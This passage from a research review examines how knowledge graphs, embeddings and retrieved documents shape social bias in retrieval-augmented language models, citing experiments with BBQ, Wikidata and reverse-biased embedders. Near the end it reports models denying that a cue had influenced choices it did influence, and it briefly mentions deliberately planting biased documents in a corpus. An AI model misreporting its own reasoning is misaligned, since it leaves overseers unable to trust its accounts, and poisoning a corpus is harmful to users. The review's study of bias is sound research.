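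Freebase, an older public graph, gave similar results. Fisher and colleagues used a subset of it, FB3M, and a method called ComplEx, which uses complex numbers and combines vectors by multiplication instead of addition. Detective, trumpeter and statistician scored as strongly male, and nurse, socialite and flight attendant as strongly female. Fisher and colleagues also ran TransE on FB3M. The two methods' lists of the 20 most female professions shared 12 entries, but their lists of the 20 most male professions shared only 4.

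None of this shows amplification by itself, because the bias score has no baseline. Kraft and Usbeck found only one study, by Bourli and Pitoura, that compared an embedding with the frequencies in its graph, and there the embedding amplified the bias. Kraft and Usbeck also report a finding that the size of a bias score doesn't compare well across types of embedding, so the measure is best for ranking professions within one type.

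### How much the findings depend on the sample and the method

Even the rankings may not be stable. Das, Guda and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity matters*, extracted the Wikidata entries of people from 13 countries and regions, from Kenya (3,220 people) to the United States (426,281). They trained TransE and ComplEx on the combined graph and used Fisher and colleagues' measure to rank occupations in each region.

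The overlap between two lists is the number of occupations on both divided by the number on either. For the 20 occupations ranked most biased, the overlap between TransE and ComplEx ranged from 0 to 0.18, so at most about 6 of the 20 matched. In Germany, the UK and the US, the two methods' lists had no occupations in common for either men or women, so a researcher's choice of method would have changed which occupations were named as the most biased.

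The overlap was much higher for the top 80 occupations in Kenya, at 0.70 for men. But the data included only 100 occupations for Kenya, so any two lists of 80 must share at least 60, and random lists would have an overlap of about 0.67.

Das and colleagues also checked whether the embeddings preserved the ranking from the raw data, which was based on the share of men with each occupation minus the share of women with it. They averaged the change in 1/rank over the top 20 occupations, which can't exceed 0.18, the value when all 20 drop far down the list. For male occupations under TransE, the average reached 0.18 in both Germany and the US. The embedding may not be the only cause, since the raw measure favors large occupations. Politicians rank high in the raw data because there are so many of them, whereas a rare occupation can have a strong bias score in the embedding.

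The lists also differed between regions. The average overlap between the American list of male occupations and the other regions' lists was 0.32 with TransE and 0.15 with ComplEx. ComplEx had the lower overlap in 25 of the 26 comparisons, although the paper's abstract describes it as the more robust method across regions. Some of the variation must come from the design, because every region used the same embedding and a region's list could contain only occupations on record there (1,886 for the US). The differences are therefore weak evidence that bias varies between cultures, and better evidence that developers should test the particular graph and method their product will use.

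### Testing predictions across 21 regions

*Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (Das, Karnam and colleagues, 2025) introduces AuditLP, which tests whether link prediction is equally accurate for different groups. The test examines the predictions users see rather than the vectors that a bias score describes. It covers 21 countries and regions.

For each occupation in a region, the researchers removed the occupation from the entries of half the people who held it, keeping the ratio of men to women the same. They then trained an embedding on the remaining data. A separate classifier took the vectors for a person, the relation "has occupation" and an occupation, and predicted whether the person held that occupation. They repeated this with four embedding methods: TransE, DistMult (a relative of ComplEx), CompGCN (a graph neural network) and GeKC (a newer method based on generative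 models). For age, they compared people aged 19 to 45 with people aged 60 to 90.

The table gives the average share of people whose real occupation the classifier recognized.

| Method | Men | Women | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 90% | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| DistMult | 84% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| CompGCN | 85% | 85% | 82% | 83% |
| GeKC | 90% | 81% | 92% | 88% |

GeKC tied for the best result for men but had the worst result for women. CompGCN had no average gender gap. The rates at which the classifiers wrongly assigned an occupation differed less, by at most 3 percentage points between men and women and at most 4 between the age groups.

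Opposite gaps can cancel out in an average, so the researchers also sorted individual occupations by bias. They call an occupation male-biased if the classifier recognizes the men who hold it more reliably than the women, or if it recognizes both equally well but wrongly assigns the occupation to men more often. In France, Germany and Spain, engineer and professor were male-biased. Police officer and boxer were biased toward younger people in many regions, and computer scientist was biased toward older people. The threshold for counting an occupation as biased was much looser for gender than for age, so the numbers of gender-biased and age-biased occupations aren't comparable.

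They then counted the occupations of each type in every region and grouped regions with similar counts. With all four methods, the groups roughly matched the division between the richer Global North and the poorer Global South, though there were exceptions. With GeKC, for example, Spain and Russia fell into the same group as Nigeria and Egypt. The match may partly reflect the amount of data, because regions with more entries have more occupations to count and they didn't adjust for the number of occupations.

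Das, Karnam and colleagues suggest that the results reflect the kinds of work women do in each part of the world. That doesn't follow, because the test measures how well a classifier recognizes women in a job, not how many women have it. The lists of occupations are also inconsistent. With TransE, businessperson, physician and photographer appear both in the list of occupations that favor men in the North and women in the South and in the list with the opposite pattern. The differences in accuracy are more convincing than the regional conclusions drawn from them.

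### How links can spread a skew

The arrangement of links affects which items a program reaches, even without an embedding. A program that follows two-way links at random will, in the long run, visit each item in proportion to its number of links. If all the statements about artists were such links, the program would reach a typical Western artist four times as often as a non-Western one. Real systems rarely follow links at random, but any search that moves from item to item along links has more routes to a well-connected person.

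Kraft and Usbeck describe a study that estimated how much each triple in Freebase contributed to gender bias in embeddings. The largest contributions came from triples that involved people of known gender and triples about items with few links. The latter may have a large effect because the model has little other information about those items.

Graph neural networks add another mechanism, *message passing*, which updates each item's vector by combining it with its neighbors' vectors, often by averaging. This helps when there is little information about a single item. *FairSIN* (2024) shows mathematically that it can also make a person's group easier to detect if people tend to be linked to others of the same group.

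Suppose a feature averages +1 in one group and −1 in another, equally large group, with a standard deviation of 5 within each. The best guess of a person's group from this feature is right 58% of the time. If each person's value is replaced with the average of 16 neighbors, 12 of whom belong to the same group as that person, the group averages shrink to +0.5 and −0.5, but the standard deviation shrinks more, to 1.25. The best guess is then right 66% of the time. If only 8 of the 16 neighbors belonged to the same group, both averages would be zero and the feature would no longer help in guessing a person's group.

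*BeMap* (2023) trained a graph network and an ordinary neural network on the same data, with the sensitive attribute removed, then trained a classifier on each network's internal vectors to recover that attribute. The classifier for the ordinary network did no better than assigning everyone to the majority group, while the one for the graph network could identify members of the minority. *FMP* (2022) measured how much message passing widened the gap between groups in simulated graphs. The increase was generally larger when more links joined members of the same group and when the graph was larger or denser.

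These experiments didn't use encyclopedic graphs like Wikidata, where many of a person's links lead to places, employers and occupations instead of other people. Two women may be connected only through an item such as a women's college or a sports league, so the effect could be weaker or take more rounds of averaging to appear. Message passing also doesn't always lead to unequal accuracy, because a vector can reveal someone's gender without making predictions about that person worse. CompGCN, which uses message passing, had no average gender gap in AuditLP.

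### From the graph to an answer

As in the Lady Susan example, a graph-based RAG system starts from the items named in a question and gives the generator some of their triples as text. Many systems first gather everything within one or two links of those items. This *subgraph* is often too large for the prompt, so they can reduce it by ranking triples by similarity, having a language model choose which links to follow, or scoring the items with a graph neural network.

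Suppose a user asks which of two painters, one French and one Kenyan, had more influence. If the Kenyan painter has no entry in the knowledge graph, the system may find nothing or match the name to somebody else. If the Kenyan painter's entry has five facts and the French painter's has twenty, the generator receives more evidence about the French painter and may fill the gap from what it learned in training. The schema may have a relation for European art prizes but none for the workshop where the Kenyan painter taught. A system that follows links has more ways to reach the French painter. If it also uses link prediction to fill in missing facts, some of the triples in the prompt could be guesses based on nationality or gender, written in the same form as the verified ones.

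If a system answered a request for a list of ten physicists by picking them at random from Wikidata, the list would include one woman on average, and about three in ten such lists would include none. Ranking physicists by number of links could increase or reduce the imbalance, depending on which physicists have the fullest entries.

Some systems use software to extract triples from a company's own documents instead of relying on a public graph, and this extraction can introduce further errors. Kraft and Usbeck describe tests in which a widely used program for finding names in text made more mistakes with women's names than with men's. Another program identified marriages more reliably for men. A person whose name the software misses won't appear in the graph, even if the documents mention them often. Both programs predate current language models, whose error rates may be quite different.

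No published experiment appears to measure social bias in the answers of a graph-based RAG system, so it is an inference that a skewed graph leads to skewed answers. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because experiments with text documents disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that stereotyped documents increased bias in all 16 models they tested, while Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that retrieval reduced bias overall. A triple about a named person also differs from a sentence that states a stereotype, and might even prevent a stereotyped guess by supplying the person's real occupation.

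BBQ is not well suited to testing whether uneven coverage in a knowledge graph changes a model's answers, because its questions are about invented people, and a graph has no facts about them. A better test would start with real people whose entries are equally complete, delete facts about one group until the entries matched the imbalance in Wikidata, and compare the answers before and after.

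## Experiments that change the retrieved documents

The most direct way to learn how documents affect bias is to change only what the system retrieves, keeping the model and questions the same. The two experiments that disagree about retrieved text both did this. Zhang and colleagues retrieved stereotypes and found more bias, while Parihar and Cheng retrieved ordinary text and found less in their main model. The type of text alone doesn't explain the different results, because another team also retrieved ordinary text, with the same model at the same size, and found a large increase in bias. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each team measured bias.

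### Stereotypes, reversals and mixtures

Zhang and colleagues put each question to a model in four conditions: alone, and with ten sentences from a collection of stereotypes, of reversals, or of both. Their measure, *Diff-Bias*, has two forms. For ambiguous questions, it is the simpler version of the BBQ score: stereotyped answers minus opposite answers, divided by the number of questions. For disambiguated questions, it compares accuracy:

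Diff-Bias = accuracy when the right answer fits the stereotype − accuracy when the right answer contradicts it

Zhang and colleagues report both forms as percentages. If a model is right 80% of the time when the secretary is the woman and 70% of the time when the secretary is the man, its score is 10.

The table gives the scores of five of the 16 models on ambiguous questions about gender. Qwen2.5 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and o4-mini is an OpenAI model that generates reasoning before its answer.

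| Model | No documents | Stereotypes | Both | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | −2.38 | 4.61 | −3.08 | −8.43 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

Stereotypes in the documents raised every model's bias score, despite the warning in the prompt. For ten of the 16 models, the 95% confidence intervals with and without documents did not overlap. The true count is probably higher, because most models' published intervals are about ±4.4 points regardless of how often the model answered "unknown", and that is too wide for a model that rarely guesses. The largest Qwen model showed almost no bias without documents, but its score still rose by more than 12 points with them, so a good initial score gave little protection.

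For two models, the researchers also varied the share of stereotypes in the collection. As the share fell from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and zero, the score of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct fell from 24.0 to 20.7, 15.4, 11.5 and 10.2. The 14B model's score also fell at every step. This is the best evidence that the content of the documents causes the change, because the number of sentences and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Averaged over three models, bias rose sharply with only three documents and leveled off or declined after five.

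Reversals had a less consistent effect. Compared with no documents, they lowered the scores of 13 models and raised those of three: o4-mini, Qwen2.5 72B Instruct and, very slightly, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Zhang and colleagues, however, write that reversals made every model less biased. With reversals, six models favored the opposite of the stereotype, including three that had already done so without documents.

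The effect also depended on the subject. These are averages of the published scores of six models on ambiguous questions:

| Subject | No documents | Stereotypes | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.6 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Race | 4.2 | 13.6 | 3.5 |
| Religion | 10.0 | 15.1 | 6.9 |
| Age | 28.9 | 29.0 | 10.9 |

Documents containing stereotypes about age barely changed the models' average score, and GPT-3.5's score fell from 41.8 to 32.6. Documents that reversed the stereotypes cut the average by more than half, so the models did respond to documents about age. They may already have been applying these stereotypes about as strongly as the stereotyped documents encouraged them to.

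Documents on one subject sometimes affected answers on another. The collection had no section on nationality, so 68% of the sentences retrieved for nationality questions were about race, and GPT-3.5's score on those questions rose from 17.8 to 24.1. The sentences retrieved for questions about sexual orientation were mostly about gender, but scores on those questions hardly changed.

When the question included a passage with enough information to answer it, stereotypes had much less influence. Stereotypes clearly raised the gender score in only three of the 16 models, including GPT-3.5, which went from −9.33 to 7.14. The accuracy of o4-mini stayed at about 96% regardless of the documents. The risk is therefore greatest when a system retrieves loosely related material for a question it lacks the facts to answer.

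For the Chinese and Japanese versions of BBQ, Zhang and colleagues machine-translated the English sentences. Averaged over five models, stereotypes raised the ambiguous gender score from 9.0 to 31.8 in Chinese and from 1.5 to 11.2 in Japanese. Reversed stereotypes lowered the Chinese score to −8.3, which reversed the direction of the bias. Age was again an exception in Japanese, where stereotypes lowered the score slightly, from 24.6 to 23.8. The translations may have weakened the Japanese results, because 16% of those checked had lost the pronouns that showed a person's gender. The effect therefore occurs in Chinese and Japanese as well as English, but translated American stereotypes are a poor guide to what a Chinese or Japanese corpus would contain.

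### The loss of "unknown" answers

Balanced guesses cancel out in Diff-Bias, so it has to be read alongside accuracy. The table combines the two published figures, on the assumption that every answer other than "unknown" named one of the two people.

| Model and documents | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, none | 98.3% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, stereotypes | 86.2% | 13.0% | 0.8% |
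| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, reversals | 84.1% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| o4-mini, none | 95.9% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| o4-mini, stereotypes | 86.5% | 11.6% | 1.9% |
| o4-mini, reversals | 80.3% | 12.3% | 7.4% |

With reversals, the Qwen model's stereotyped answers rose from less than 1% to 8%, but its Diff-Bias was only 0.79 because opposite answers rose almost as much. With o4-mini, reversals produced slightly more stereotyped answers than stereotypes did. Adding counter-stereotypes to balance a corpus could therefore expose more users to stereotyped answers, even if the average looks fair.

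The share of "unknown" answers fell with all three collections in 14 of the 16 models. The two exceptions were small models trained largely on Japanese, which rarely answered "unknown" in the first place.

One possible reason is that a list of sentences about men and women suggests that gender is relevant to the question, whether the sentences reinforce stereotypes or reverse them. Another is that many of the reversals were weak. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate sentences retrieved from the reversal collection on a scale from −3 (a strong reversal) to 3 (a strong stereotype). With ten sentences per question, the average was −0.38, close to neutral. The experiment didn't include a condition with ten sentences about an unrelated topic, such as the weather, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

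### What cleaning a corpus achieved

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) reported a similar loss of "unknown" answers earlier, in *No Free Lunch*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models, which newer models have since replaced, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. They asked how much it helps to remove biased material before a system can retrieve it, which is still a practical question.

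One study considered three levels of care in cleaning the corpus. At the first level, nobody cleans it. To test this case, the researchers mixed fair and unfair samples, varying the unfair share from 0% to 100%, and used them in three tasks. In one task, a model had to predict whether an American student's reading score was high or low, and the unfair samples gave every girl a high score and every boy a low one. Across the tasks, 20% unfair samples were enough to produce biased responses, and most models became less fair as the share increased.

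At the second level, someone removes the best-known biases, such as those about race and gender, but misses others. To simulate this, Hu and colleagues combined fair samples on one subject with unfair samples on another. GPT-4o's answers about race became less fair when the corpus contained biased samples about nationality, sexual orientation or gender identity. GPT-4o mini showed a different pattern. Sometimes biased samples made answers on another subject fairer, as happened with physical appearance. Some of these differences may be noise, because there were no more than 100 samples per subject.

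At the third level, the corpus contains only fair samples. The two GPT models were still less fair on BBQ questions about age, gender and socioeconomic status than without retrieval, and they chose "unknown" less often. Hu and colleagues conclude that retrieved information makes a model more confident, so it gives a definite answer where it would otherwise have stayed neutral.

However, the "clean" documents in the BBQ test were not neutral prose but other BBQ scenarios in which the facts settled the question, together with the correct answers. Every document in the prompt thus described people much like those in the question and gave a definite answer about them, a pattern that a model could easily copy. The result shows that worked examples with definite answers can discourage a model from answering "unknown", but it is weak evidence that a clean set of manuals or news articles would do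 the same.

Their Llama results also suggest that bias scores can be misleading on their own. The Llama models looked fairer than the GPT models on BBQ, but they answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so they may have been guessing. Hu and colleagues add that someone could deliberately make a system less fair by planting biased documents in its corpus.

### Ordinary text and a choice of two words

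Parihar and Cheng object that single sentences are unlike the documents real systems retrieve. They gave the model five passages of about 250 words that had not been selected for stereotypes. The passages came from either Wikipedia articles or a random sample of C4, a large collection of web pages.

Their main test uses sentences with a blank and offers two words to fill it. For "The chess player was ___", the choices might be "Asian", which fits a stereotype, and "Hispanic", which doesn't. The score for each sentence is

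bias = max(0, log P(stereotyped word) − log P(opposite word))

where P is the probability that the model gives to the word. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average was 2.72 without documents, 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with web pages. If every sentence had exactly the average score and the logarithms are natural ones, the stereotyped word would go from 15 times as probable as the other word to 10 times. Retrieval therefore reduced the preference for stereotypes but left a strong one. The score fell in nine of ten categories. The exception was socioeconomic status, where it rose from 2.07 to 2.58 with Wikipedia and 2.48 with web pages.

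This result is hard to interpret because the score replaces negative values with zero, which ignores how strongly a model favors the opposite word in other sentences. Suppose a model has a difference of +4 on one sentence and −4 on another. Its average score is 2, although it has no overall lean. If documents make the model less certain and the differences shrink to +3 and −3, the score falls to 1.5, but the balance between stereotyped and opposite choices hasn't changed. Some of the reported reduction could have this cause. The test also can't detect the loss of neutral answers that Zhang and colleagues found, because it has no "unknown" option.

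Two other tests let the model write freely and compared the tone of its responses about different groups. In BOLD, where the model completes unfinished sentences, the overall score fell from 6.32 to 5.31 with retrieval from Wikipedia and 4.78 with retrieval from web pages. In HolisticBias, which uses conversational prompts such as a question about Deaf people, it fell from 0.50 to 0.36 and 0.44. Tone did become less unequal, but this may be only because long passages make all the responses sound more like the source text. Parihar and Cheng attribute the improvement to the diversity of the documents, but they didn't vary that diversity. Their evidence is that bias scores correlated less strongly with measures of tone, such as toxicity, after retrieval.

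The experiments mostly used one model and ran each condition once. A second model, Mistral 7B, improved on both tests of tone, but its overall score on the two-word test rose from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and 1.56 with web pages. Seven of the ten categories got worse with both sources, and the score for socioeconomic status rose from 1.44 to about 2.6. Socioeconomic status is the only category in which both models clearly became more biased, so it is a good subject for further tests.

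### Reasoning before answering

Parihar and Cheng also asked Llama 3 to explain its reasoning step by step, citing the documents, before it chose a word. This technique, called *chain-of-thought prompting*, often makes models more accurate, but in this experiment it increased the overall bias score when the prompt contained documents.

| Documents | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
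| None | 2.72 | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia | 2.33 | 3.41 |
| Web pages | 2.31 | 3.53 |

Retrieval reduced the bias score when the model answered directly but increased it when the model reasoned. Without documents, reasoning made almost no difference. Parihar and Cheng write that the benefits of retrieval persist when the model reasons, but they base this on correlations with measures of tone, not on the bias score.

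The documents may give the model material to argue for the stereotyped word. But the one-sided score may exaggerate the effect, because a model that has argued for a word is likely to give it a very high probability. If reasoning made the model more certain of its choices, stereotyped or not, the score would rise even if the model picked stereotyped words no more often. Counting its choices with and without reasoning would show how much of the increase comes from picking stereotyped words more often.

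The researchers tested whether the written reasoning affected the answer by cutting explanations short and making the model answer at once. These early answers matched the final one only 60% of the time, which suggests that the later steps changed the outcome. They also report that 75% of the words in the explanations appeared in the retrieved documents, but this is weaker evidence because any long passage contains many common words.

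Reasoning can also affect bias without retrieval. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) compared three reasoning models, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary models of the same size. The reasoning models did worse on ambiguous BBQ questions. In the largest pair, the absolute Diff-Bias was 5.2 for the reasoning model and 1.0 for the ordinary model, but the reasoning model was more accurate on questions with clear evidence (95.4% against 89.7%). The models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

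When Luo and colleagues turned off reasoning in two models, average accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points and bias increased. Annotators examined 300 of the study's wrong answers and found that 85% of the reasoning relied on a stereotype and 74% brought in details that weren't in the question. A RAG system adds many more details that a model could misuse in this way, although Luo and colleagues didn't test retrieval.

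The results for o4-mini don't fit a simple claim that reasoning either causes or prevents bias. Its score rose by 7.6 points with stereotyped documents, compared with 12.7 points for the largest Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues had no version of o4-mini that answered without reasoning, so they couldn't tell whether reasoning caused the smaller rise.

### Small and large models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that sorted sentences by stereotype, tested seven models with ordinary text in *The Other Side of the Coin*. They showed each model 1,000 stereotyped statements and asked whether it agreed. The table gives the share a model agreed with when Contriever, an embedder-based retriever, supplied three passages.

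| Model | No documents | Web pages | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 57.1% | 43.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 39.6% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 25.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.6% | 23.1% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Retrieval made the three smallest models with a stated size worse and the other four better. The team concludes that size decides the outcome, and suggests that small models can't judge how a passage should affect their answer. Results from the Llama family support the conclusion about size. The 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 agreed with the same share of statements without documents, but retrieval made the 8B version worse and the 70B version better. The paper gives no sizes for GPT-4o mini or the two GLM models (from the Chinese company Zhipu), so their results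 provide little evidence about the effect of size.

The jump from 2% to 57% in the smallest model is suspicious, because a model that small may have had trouble following the instruction once the prompt contained three long passages, and may have started to say "yes" to almost anything. The test can't rule this out, since its score counts only agreement with stereotypes. A matching set of harmless false statements would have shown whether the model had become more biased or just more likely to agree with any statement.

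Size does not protect a model in general, either. The 72B Qwen model became much more biased when its documents were stereotypes. A large model may be good at ignoring irrelevant passages but still follow sentences that point towards an answer. It is also easier to reject an openly offensive statement when asked "Do you agree?" than to notice the stereotype behind a question about who the secretary was.

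### Explaining the disagreement

Llama 3 8B appears in three of these experiments, which makes it possible to compare them while holding the model roughly constant.

| Experiment | Documents | Measure | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 stereotyped sentences | Diff-Bias (gender) | 5.65 | 14.68 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 sentences of both kinds | Diff-Bias (gender) | 5.65 | 6.80 |
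| Zhang, Li and colleagues | 3 web passages | Agreement with stereotypes | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| Parihar and Cheng | 5 web passages | One-sided word score | 2.72 | 2.31 |

The first two rows differ only in the content of the documents, so that content explains the difference in their results. It doesn't explain the difference between the last two rows. Both teams used ordinary web text and took test sentences from the CrowS-Pairs dataset, and their results changed in the same direction when they switched to Wikipedia. Yet one team found four times as much bias and the other found less.

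Length probably doesn't explain that gap, since three passages of 512 tokens come to roughly 1,150 words and five passages of 250 words come to 1,250. Length could still help explain why the single sentences had such a strong effect, because a stereotype may have less influence inside a long passage about something else than in a list of ten blunt statements. Testing this would require placing the same stereotyped sentences in passages of different lengths, which none of these teams did.

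The relevance of the retrieved documents may also matter. Corrective RAG, one of the systems that Zhang and colleagues tried, searches again if the retrieved documents seem wrong for the question. With the stereotype collection, this raised the score of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 24.0 with ordinary retrieval to 30.0. Stereotypes may therefore do more harm when they fit the question better, though this result comes from only one model. The web pages in *The Other Side of the Coin* came from a benchmark about finance, sports, music, films and general knowledge, so many of them probably had nothing to do with the stereotypes in the test. If so, the small models were reacting more to long, irrelevant text than to its content.

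The results for ordinary text most likely conflict because the experiments used different measures. A distracted model might agree with more statements because "yes" is an easy answer, which raises the agreement rate, and also become less certain which of two words belongs in a blank, which lowers the word score. The same reaction to the same passages could therefore count as more bias in one experiment and less in the other. Applying all three measures to one model and one set of passages would be enough to test this hypothesis.

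Until someone does this, the experiments are useful for different questions. Those with sorted sentences show how much a corpus can increase a model's bias in an unfavorable case, but not how often real corpora contain such sentences. Those with ordinary passages are closer to normal use, but the effect on bias varies with the model and the test. A developer can't conclude from either result that a particular corpus is safe.

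### Newer models

The newest model in these retrieval experiments is o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested several later models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, though not the current generation. They added short cues, rather than retrieved documents, to BBQ questions about age and socioeconomic status, such as a claim that a survey had favored one group, and then repeated the test with the groups swapped. They also removed the "unknown" option, so the results show which group a model tends to pick when it has to choose, but not whether it would pick one if it could answer "unknown".

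The cues changed how often a model picked a given group by an average of 17.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points when the test was rerun without a cue. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose one age group 47% of the time without a cue. Adding one sentence about what a thoughtful assistant would do changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named. Newer models can evidently still be very sensitive to a sentence or two of context.

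Reasoning weakened the effect of appeals to emotion and to the user's preferences, but strengthened that of worked examples. These examples resemble the question-and-answer documents that Hu and colleagues used, so a reasoning model might follow such documents more closely than other text.

Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. This was rare in most models, but it accounted for 73% of the statistically significant effects on BBQ in GPT-5.2 without reasoning. If retrieved documents can also have the opposite effect, adding counter-stereotypes to a corpus could make some models more biased. When Blandfort and colleagues asked the models about such cases afterwards, the models usually identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice. Because a model's own account is unreliable, developers have to compare its answers with and without the documents to find out whether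 the documents influence them.

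## Experiments on the retriever: who is found and in what order

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose what kind of text the system could retrieve. But the retriever itself can return documents mostly about one group, even when the question doesn't mention any group. Several teams have measured how this skew arises and how much of it reaches the answer. Their results suggest that an unbiased retriever often isn't enough to produce balanced answers, because the generator is biased too.

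### How a neutral question returns mostly men

In *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (not the team that studied cooking pictures) tracked gender bias through each stage of a system. They wrote 220 questions, such as "Name a person known for working as a physicist", with four wordings for each of 55 occupations. For each question, the GTE-base embedder retrieved one biography from a corpus of the opening paragraphs of 73,817 Wikipedia biographies. The bias score is the number of women minus the number of men, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women).

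| Stage | Men | Women | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 55,043 | 18,774 | −0.49 |
| Retrieved biographies | 198 | 22 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B, no documents | 118 | 102 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B, one biography | 198 | 22 | −0.80 |

The published counts for each occupation show roughly how much of this skew came from the corpus. If the retriever had picked a random person from the right occupation each time, about 22% of the biographies would have been about women, or 49 out of 220. It returned 22 biographies of women, less than half as many. The corpus therefore explains much of the skew, and the embedder added to it. The embedder may respond to gender directly or to some other feature that is more common in men's biographies, such as an opening paragraph entirely about the person's work.

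Ranking can make a small preference much larger. Suppose ten biographies fit a question almost equally well, five about men and five about women, and the embedder scores every woman's biography slightly lower than every man's. The women's biographies then rank sixth to tenth, and if the system passes only the top five documents to the generator, it receives none of them.

Llama's answers had exactly the same split as the retrieved biographies, but the design made this likely. The model had to choose between the names of the best-matching man and the best-matching woman, so the retrieved biography should always have been about one of them, and the prompt told it to answer "based on the CONTEXT". The experiment shows that a skew in retrieval can pass into the answers in full, but a model with different instructions might follow its documents less closely. The questions also weren't all neutral,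 since one of the 55 occupations was "nobleman".

### 120 embedders with different biases

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, changed only the embedder and used the same kind of bias score on two sets of questions. The 145 test questions on gender each asked for a person, usually a public figure, and had both male and female correct answers. The 200 on politics asked the model to choose between a liberal and a conservative statement, and scores ran from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative). GPT-4o mini labeled the documents. On political leaning, it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other only 64% of the time, so the political scores are less reliable.

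Before any changes, the documents that GTE-base retrieved for the gender questions scored −0.25. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.52 without documents and −0.62 with them, so the combined system was more skewed than either part. On politics, the same model's score went from −0.85 to −0.50 with documents that scored −0.43. The separate scores therefore poorly predicted whether retrieval would increase or reduce the bias.

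The team then trained GTE-base to place questions closer to documents about women and further from documents about men. For politics, they trained it to favor conservative documents over liberal ones. Heavy training can damage an embedder, so they trained only the last one to four layers in some versions, and in others averaged the trained embedder's weights with the original's. They also varied the learning rate and training time, producing 60 embedders for each subject. Kim and colleagues took 20 from each set, spread evenly across the range of bias, and connected them to six generators: three sizes of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. Each system retrieved one document per question.

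One question asked for a person known for leading a civil rights movement. The original embedder found a passage about Martin Luther King Jr., and the largest Llama model named him. A retrained embedder found a passage about Rosa Parks, and the same model named her. Both answers are correct, so a user who saw only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

### Why a neutral embedder is not enough

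For each generator, the results lay close to a straight line:

R = s × E + L + error

R is the bias of the system's answers, E is the bias of the retrieved documents (including any bias from the corpus), and L is the generator's own bias without documents. The sensitivity s is how much R changes when E changes. If s is 1, R changes by the same amount as E, and if s is 0, E has no effect on R.

For example, Llama 8B's own bias is −0.52. Suppose, using invented values, that s is 0.6 and the error is zero. With a neutral embedder, E is 0 and R is −0.52, so 76% of the answers still name men. To make R zero, E has to be 0.52/0.6 = 0.87, so roughly 93% of the documents must be about women.

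Because s is below 1, the answers shift less than the documents. Raising E by 0.5 raises R by 0.3. If s were 0.4, a balanced system would need an E of 1.3, which is impossible because the scale ends at 1. Kim and colleagues found a real case of this in Qwen 2 7B, whose political answers they could not balance with any embedder.

For gender, the actual balance points were less extreme. They ranged from 0.32 to 0.38 for the three Llama models and the larger Gemma model, so about two-thirds of the documents had to be about women. Kim and colleagues call an embedder *reverse-biased* if it is biased in the opposite direction from the generator. Their 109-million-parameter embedder could offset the bias of a 405-billion-parameter generator. For politics, the balance point varied much more, from −0.22 for the larger Gemma model to 0.04 for the largest Llama and 0.53 for Mistral. An embedder that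 balances one generator can therefore leave another skewed.

The error term is also not random. Llama 8B's score was −0.62 with documents at −0.25, and about zero with documents at 0.38. A line through these two points has a slope of 0.98 and gives −0.37 for a neutral embedder, whereas the model alone scored −0.52. The same calculation gives −0.31 to −0.36 for the other three generators, whose own biases were −0.51 to −0.61. These are rough estimates from two points each, but they all suggest that having a document weakens the generator's own preference even if the document favors neither group. Men would still make up about two-thirds of the answers in that case. A developer who put the generator's own score into the formula would overcorrect, so developers have to test the whole system with its actual generator and realistic questions.

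### Costs and limits of reverse bias

Reverse-biased embedders remained good at finding relevant documents on average. The original embedder scored 0.526 on a standard test that grades the first result from 0 to 1. Embedders that balanced the gender answers scored 0.519 to 0.528, and those that balanced the political answers scored 0.481 to 0.526. Strengthening the part of each query's vector that pointed toward the word "female" also shifted the answers, but it lowered the retrieval score to between 0.38 and 0.42.

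Kim and colleagues tried picking a document at random from the top three or top eight, giving better matches a higher chance, but the bias hardly changed because most of those documents were about men too.

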